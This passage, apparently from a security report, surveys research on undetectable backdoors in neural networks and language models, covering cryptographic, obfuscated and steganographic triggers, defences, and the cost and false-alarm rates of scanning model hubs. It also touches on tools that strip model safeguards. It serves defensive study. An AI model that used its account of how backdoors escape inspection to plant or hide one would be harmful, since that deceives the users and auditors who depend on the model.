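An inspector might spot the signature mechanism in the weights, so an attacker would want to disguise it. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that an attacker can do this if honest developers also disguise their networks. Developers might do so to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two programs behave the same way, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart.

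The result covers any training method followed by this kind of obfuscation. The backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the weights, and it is non-replicable. Text has no insignificant digits to alter, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. For example, choosing between "big" and "large" could carry one bit, so a 256-bit signature would take 256 such choices.

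They describe the constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use and that the "honest" networks in the theorem are contrived because they must contain obfuscated circuits too.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) designed cryptographic backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They write the mechanism directly into the weights instead of training it in, as Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Draguns and colleagues call these backdoors "unelicitable", which is weaker than undetectable because an inspector who can't make the model misbehave might still notice the circuit responsible.

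Bogdanov and colleagues allowed the detector unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The attacker chooses a secret vector and the matrix together, so that adding the vector to an input barely changes the output. Untampered random matrices of this shape almost always have such vectors too, but finding one is as hard as solving lattice problems. The attacker's only advantage is already knowing one, and planting it leaves almost no trace in the file.

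The statistical distance between the backdoored and honest models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. If it compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the distance is 0.1, and a detector that receives either kind of model with equal probability would be right at most 55 percent of the time, however powerful its computer. But the backdoor only makes two very different inputs look alike to the model. A small experiment with pictures of ankle boots suggests that this could produce a false match in an image system. It wouldn't make a coding model write insecure programs.

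| Theorem | Models covered | Detector sees the weights | Attacker controls | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | Any | No | The finished model | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units | Yes | Random numbers in training | Lattice problems are hard |
| ReLU version | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Yes | Random numbers in training | Planted clique is hard |
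| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that developers obfuscate | Yes | The finished model | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other restrictions | Yes | Random numbers in the first layer | None for undetectability, but lattice hardness stops others from finding the key |

### Recognising a triggered input

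A defender who can't judge a file in advance may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a function f* that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
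4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which.

The defender has the function's full description. The key assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the roles of the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was backdoored.

If computing power is unlimited, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "yes if x exceeds some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. Some threshold gives either answer for a single number, but no threshold gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. The defender's best possible error rate is proportional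 to d × ε.

The defender achieves this by repeatedly learning a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs. Most of these samples contain no altered output, so most of the new functions predict the original function's output. If a majority of them differ from the suspect function on the input in question, the defender rejects that input. For d = 10 and ε of one in a million, the defender learns each new function from about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives an error rate of about 0.015 percent.

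This general method takes exponential time, but some classes, such as decision trees, have a fast defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches any particular leaf that is 30 or more tests deep with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, so the chance of needing 30 or more tests is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million.

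Suppose a backdoored tree differs from the original on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. The trigger's paths through the two trees must contain at least 60 questions in total, because otherwise more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs would follow the same two paths and get different answers. The path through the original almost certainly has fewer than 30 questions, so the path through the backdoored tree has more than 30. The defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs 30 or more.

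Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence covers all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient monitor could protect every possible network. The result does not rule out a defence for the networks that ordinary training produces. But an attacker who uploads a language model chooses the trigger, which the central rule of the game forbids.

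### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs. The defender replaces the user's question with several random questions whose answers determine the answer to the original one.

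A program that adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, might give a wrong answer to 37 + 58. A user can still get the right answer without asking for 37 + 58. She picks a random number, say 80, and asks for 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 58 − 80, which gives 78. Then she asks for 17 + 78 and gets 95. If the program is wrong on a random 15 percent of questions, all three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

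The method in this example works only if the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could instead corrupt every sum that contains 37, which affects only about 2 percent of sums but defeats the method for this user. The theorems handle such attackers by making each question, taken alone, look like a typical input.

One theorem assumes that the correct answers lie close to a linear function and inputs are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. Suppose the correct answer is 3x + 2, but a backdoored model returns 0 at x = 10. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 4 and 7, and gets 14 and 23. The line through those answers gives 32 at x = 10, the correct answer. Repeating this and taking the median protects against an occasional bad point. The defender doesn't need the model's weights, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

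The required accuracy grows with the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, the basic guarantee requires the model's usual answers to be 20,000 times as accurate as the answer the defender wants. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. All of these results assume that the model is accurate on most inputs, which the defender can test, and that the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, which an attacker cannot change.

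Code has no comparable structure that anyone knows how to use. The programmer can't turn a request for a login function into random, unrelated requests and calculate the login function from the answers. She could reword the request several times, but an attacker could choose a trigger that survives rewording, such as the name of her company.

### From theorem to downloaded file

The attacker in these theorems resembles a dishonest uploader, who controls the whole file and doesn't have to reveal how it was made. The models are less similar, because a language model has many trained layers, while the white-box theorems of 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay random. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether those backdoors could survive further training. The theorem about obfuscation extends to language models, but developers don't normally obfuscate the models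 they publish on hubs, so an obfuscated one would stand out.

The black-box theorem has the fewest restrictions, and it best fits a customer who uses a model through a hosted service. The programmer has the weights, so she can look for the mechanism. Even so, the theorem implies that a model could pass every behavioural test and every search for a trigger and still contain a backdoor.

A backdoored model can be undetectable only if there are many possible honestly produced models it could be mistaken for. A plain conversion with known settings has only one correct result, so anyone who has the original model can repeat the conversion and compare the results to detect any change, whatever cryptography the attacker used.

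A fine-tuned model is harder to check because honest fine-tuning can produce many different models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case with pretrained models. Each clean model in the paper is a fixed, benign model plus random noise, and the backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from the clean ones. Subtracting the benign model shouldn't help an inspector, since what remains looks like noise in both cases.

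But the proof assumes that a sound detector would accept the noisy clean models. A hub could reject that assumption, because noise has no obvious use in a finished model and real fine-tuning makes changes that are not random. It could refuse any copy that differs from its declared base only by what looks like noise, though this would also block a few odd but harmless uploads.

The theorems prove that a carefully designed backdoor can escape detection, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers are likely to use are hard to find. Most backdoors in published tests come from ordinary training on poisoned examples, and several detectors that examine the weights caught most of those they were tested on. Kaneko proves that backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples can't have the one-sided secrecy of cryptography. The labels indicate which examples contain the trigger,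 and training a model to recognise triggers means learning the rule behind them. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same training procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, the defender did no better than chance, but neither did the attacker, because the model couldn't learn the rule.

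The result does not apply to attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. It also covers only working out the rule from known triggers, not detecting a backdoor in an unfamiliar file. An investigator who has collected hundreds of triggered prompts after an attack could use it, but the programmer has just downloaded her copy and has no such prompts.

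## Checking millions of public models

A hub that checked its millions of models would have more information than the programmer does, including many of the originals, the earlier versions of each file and a record of who uploaded what. But almost all of its models are harmless, while laboratory tests often use about as many altered models as clean ones. An alarm on a hub is therefore much more likely to be false than one in a laboratory test.

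### Precision when harm is rare

Precision is the share of flagged copies that are truly harmful. If h is the share of all copies that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

In the test by Zeng and colleagues, the script with five weight measurements flagged 32 edited checkpoints and three clean ones, so 91 percent of its alarms were correct. Suppose a hub ran the same script on the 226,310 GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan, and five of them were harmful. At a detection rate of 91.4 percent and a false positive rate of 9.7 percent, the script would flag four or five harmful repositories and about 22,000 harmless ones. About one alarm in 4,800 would be correct, a precision of 0.02 percent.

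The detector and the count in this example come from different kinds of harm. Düzgün's five repositories contained malware or altered templates, whereas the script looks for edited neurons and would have no particular reason to flag them. Nobody knows how many public models have edited weights. Even if they were far more common than the known malware, most alarms would be false:

| Harmful copies among 226,310 | Harmful copies flagged | Harmless copies flagged | Precision |
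|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 21,950 | 0.02% |
| 226 (one in 1,000) | 207 | 21,930 | 0.9% |
| 2,263 (one in 100) | 2,068 | 21,730 | 8.7% |

The false positive rate on a real hub could also be higher than 9.7 percent. Zeng and colleagues describe their clean checkpoints as pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled models. A hub also hosts merges, quantized copies and hobbyists' experiments, whose weights may be more unusual.

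With five harmful copies, half of the alarms would be right only if the false positive rate were about 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector was this accurate, a tester would have to run it on about 150,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Published tests are nowhere near that size. The leak-based scanner's result of no false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a rate as high as

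1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21 percent.

On the GGUF repositories, a rate of 21 percent would mean more than 46,000 false alarms.

### The cost of checking everything

File scans are quick. Cisco says its free antivirus engine, ClamAV, can find unsafe code in pickle-based model files "in milliseconds, not minutes". Reading all the weights takes longer. The GGUF repositories total 2.56 petabytes and average about 11 gigabytes each, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer 11 gigabytes in about nine seconds. Audits by AI agents take the longest. Zeng and colleagues gave an agent up to two hours with each checkpoint.

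| Check | Time per model | Time for 226,310 models, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus scan | 10 milliseconds (assumed) | 38 minutes |
| Reading all the weights | 9 seconds | 24 days |
| Audit by an AI agent | Up to 2 hours | Up to 52 years |

A hub could audit the GGUF repositories in a month by running about 630 audits at once. Auditing all 3.27 million public models in the same time would require about 9,100 at once. The cost depends on the auditor and the size of the models. At an assumed $5 an hour per audit, one pass would cost up to $2.3 million for the GGUF repositories and up to $33 million for the whole hub. Fortune (2026) put Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year.

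Auditing every public model once would not be enough, because people keep uploading new ones. At the reported rate of about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, that family alone would keep about 17 auditors working around the clock. Any change to a model's weights would also require a new audit.

The hub would then need people to investigate the alarms. At half an hour each, the 22,000 false alarms would take one reviewer about six working years. A day each is more realistic for a suspicious pattern in the weights, which would bring the total to about a hundred working years. AI auditors raise fewer false alarms, but GPT-6 Astra never cleared a checkpoint, so a hub that relied on it would have some 224,000 GGUF repositories that were neither cleared nor flagged.

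### Combining cheap and costly checks

A hub can save most of this expense by giving the costly check only to copies that a cheap one has flagged. If it acts only when both checks raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

detection rate = d₁ × d₂ and false positive rate = f₁ × f₂.

If the script with five measurements selected the copies for Astra to audit, Astra would run about 22,000 audits instead of 226,310, and the maximum machine time would fall from 52 years to five. The false positive rate would fall from 9.7 to 0.09 percent, leaving about 210 harmless copies for people to review. The detection rate would also fall, from 91 to 67 percent, because Astra classified only 73 percent of the edited checkpoints as edited.

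The figure of 210 is probably too low, because both checks examine the same weights. A harmless model with a few oddly large neurons might trigger both. In the worst case, the script would flag every clean model that Astra wrongly flags, and the combination would have Astra's false positive rate of about 1 percent, or 2,200 harmless copies. A hub can't tell which figure is closer to the truth until someone runs both checks on the same large set of clean models.

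Two of the five measurements overlap because they are calculated from the same three numbers, the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Used separately, they wrongly flagged 14 and 10 of the 31 clean test checkpoints, and used together they flagged 10. The other three, which include the direction of a neuron's weights, wrongly flagged three clean checkpoints and caught 28 of the 35 edited ones. Adding the overlapping pair to these three raised the number caught to 32 without adding false alarms, so the pair helped only when combined with measurements that use different information.

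Attackers can also cause detectors to fail together. Someone who can download the hub's detectors can keep adjusting a file until it passes all of them, even if the detectors make independent errors on ordinary models.

A hub can act on a single alert from any check that almost never raises false alarms. Such checks include comparing hashes with a list of known malicious files, looking for unexplained bytes after the last tensor, and comparing templates with an approved set. These cover different parts of the download, so each helps the hub catch more without adding thousands of cases to review.

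Auditing the most popular models first would protect the most people per hour of computing, but it would leave less popular models unchecked. ThreatRoundup lists 1,488 downloads for one of Mir2k's two trojan-carrying models and 458 for the other. A hub that audited only models with more than 2,000 downloads would have skipped both.

### What hubs do now

Hugging Face relies mainly on scans and warnings. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file at each commit, although the size limit KIberblick reports would exempt most large weight files. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the repository's page displays a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. A missing warning doesn't mean that a file passed, because a file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

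Outside companies add their own scans. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, announced a collaboration with Hugging Face and support for several scanners designed for model files. According to Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, VirusTotal continuously scans more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code in a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner also analyses what the code does.

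Users can also report a repository, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that a report opens a public discussion, which alerts the attacker as well as other users. Hugging Face can act quickly once convinced, as it did against the AI agent's 13 repositories in November.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists two-factor authentication, signed commits and "trusted publishers", a feature for automated uploads. These measures make it harder to take over a publisher's account but, like signatures in general, do little to stop someone from uploading a harmfully modified model from a new account.

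The rules on uncensored models are harder to apply. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives platforms' terms, Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and it can remove content or suspend accounts. Stokel-Walker reported that in early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same developer's other abliterated GLM-5.3 model stayed up, as did several models by other people advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

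It isn't obvious what a consistent rule would achieve. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a tool that removes a model's safeguards with two lines of instructions, sometimes in a few minutes, so a determined user could replace a banned model. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that criminals could do this themselves but sees a difference between that and distributing the results to everyone. Even with an audit for abliteration, a hub would still have to decide which uncensored models to allow.

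Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could change what the hub can afford. Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on 3 September that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion. Huang promised to keep the hub open to models from every developer and wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement doesn't include a new security check or a deadline for one, but an analyst quoted by CIO Dive thought the deal could bring more security resources. At the assumed $5 an hour, auditing the whole hub would cost about a quarter of 1 percent of the purchase price, so money would be less of an obstacle than false alarms.

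### Copies that a takedown does not reach

Disabling a repository on a hub stops further downloads from it but doesn't remove the copies already on people's computers. Düzgün advises people who downloaded Mir2k's models to scan their local GGUF files and search their computers for traces of the malware.

After withdrawing a harmful model, a hub might be able to notify users who were logged in when they downloaded it, but not people who used no account or got the file from a colleague. Publishing the hashes of withdrawn files would protect more people, because programs such as LM Studio could check the list before loading a model. The list would catch only exact copies, so the hub would have to rely on uploaders' declarations to find new quantizations and merges of the harmful model.

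Other hubs may also keep their copies, like the one KIberblick found on Ollama. If hubs agreed on what to remove, shared lists of hashes would let them remove such copies within minutes.

Users may organise to save banned models that they want. 404 Media found more than 5,000 models made for imitating real people on Hugging Face after Civitai, another hub, had announced a ban on such models. Users had coordinated on Discord to download the models and upload them again. People might well do the same for uncensored models, though few would do it for a trojan. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has the narrower aim of restricting content that attackers are actively using to deliver malware. It makes these restrictions temporary where feasible and does not try to purge every copy of software that also has legitimate uses.

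### Who is responsible

Deliberately spreading malware is a crime in many countries, whatever form the file takes. ConductAtlas mentions the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain. It is less clear who has to check models for malware. The responsibility could fall on the original developer, the person who modified the model, the hub or the user, and two European laws divide the duties among them differently.

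The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one that poses systemic risk.

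Few of these modifications come close to using a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold for making the modifier a provider. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with seven billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning that model on ten million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, 500,000 times fewer than the threshold. Quantization, abliteration and editing a few neurons also take little computing. The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork, but it is unrelated to whether a change is harmful.

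Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act exempts free and open-source software that its makers do not monetise. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidance, a donation link does not normally make software commercial. Organisations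 that support open-source projects over the long term can count as "stewards" under the Act. Stewards need a security policy and must report some incidents, but the Commission notes that they can't be fined.

| Party | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Provider of its own model, with fewer duties if the model is open source | Manufacturer if it monetises the software |
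| Modifier | Provider only above a third of the original's training compute | Manufacturer if the modification is substantial and the copy is supplied commercially |
| Hub | Not a provider of models that others develop and publish under their own names | Not a distributor merely because it hosts software |
| Company that sells a product containing the copy | Depends on the product and its use | Manufacturer, with a duty to check the components it uses |

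The hub's position under the Cyber Resilience Act comes from the law's preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 20*. A hub that supplied software as part of its own business could still count as a distributor. The Act defines open-source software by its source code, which leaves some doubt about whether model weights qualify when their training code and data are secret. The Commission may publish further guidance on how the two laws fit together.

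These laws probably give nobody a duty to check the programmer's free 4-bit copy for a backdoor. The stranger who converted it charges nothing and used little computing power, the original developer did not make it, and the hub only hosts it. If her employer built the model into a product and sold it in the EU, the company would have to exercise due diligence over the model. The main legal pressure therefore falls on a company that may have had no part in making the model and lacks the hub's records.

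Guidance in the United States is voluntary. In April 2024, the National Security Agency and its partners advised organisations to inspect imported models in an isolated environment and scan them before use. Political debate in 2026 has focused more on whether to restrict open models than on how to check copies. House members attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April, and TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* describes how the break-in at Hugging Face revived the argument over open-weight AI.

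### Mandatory checks and small contributors

The case for requiring hubs to check models is that they can do it with the least effort. Thousands of people may download the same file, and few of them will compare its length with its tensor table or read its template. The hub can do both once for everyone. Voluntary checking has also missed problems that easy checks would have caught, such as Mir2k's extra bytes. Zeng and colleagues go further and recommend that hubs use AI agents to audit every model's weights and show users the result before they download the model. They also recommend telling users that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety.

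Much of the harm from false alarms would fall on small contributors. If a hub blocked every model that the five-measurement script flagged, a hobbyist with 20 harmless models would have an 87 percent chance of having at least one blocked, assuming independent errors. A large company could assign someone to appeal, but the hobbyist might stop publishing, and users would then lose the conversions that let them run models on ordinary laptops. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* describes two years of work with European policymakers to keep the new laws from inadvertently harming open source.

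The harm from a false alarm depends on how the hub responds. A hub that removes a file because it contains a hidden Windows program will seldom wrong anyone, and the uploader can verify the finding. A score from a weight classifier gives the uploader nothing to correct. The score might justify a closer look, but at a precision of 0.02 percent, even a public warning label would damage the reputations of thousands of innocent people.

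Expensive requirements would also favour the largest hub. A new competitor could not easily spend millions of dollars on audits, and people already depend heavily on Hugging Face. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that the hub's address is the default in its software library, and that Nvidia's promises of neutrality are only statements in a blog post. According to Fortune, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it didn't want a single dominant investor. If one company both sold the hardware and decided which models passed, developers would have reason to worry about even its honest decisions.

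SiliconANGLE argues that the threat of users leaving restrains Nvidia more than any promise, since anyone can copy Hugging Face's open-source software and start another hub. But a new hub would also need storage for petabytes of weights, and would at first lack the accounts and history that help users judge an upload. Lawmakers could reduce large hubs' advantage by requiring only cheap checks that any hub can run with free tools.
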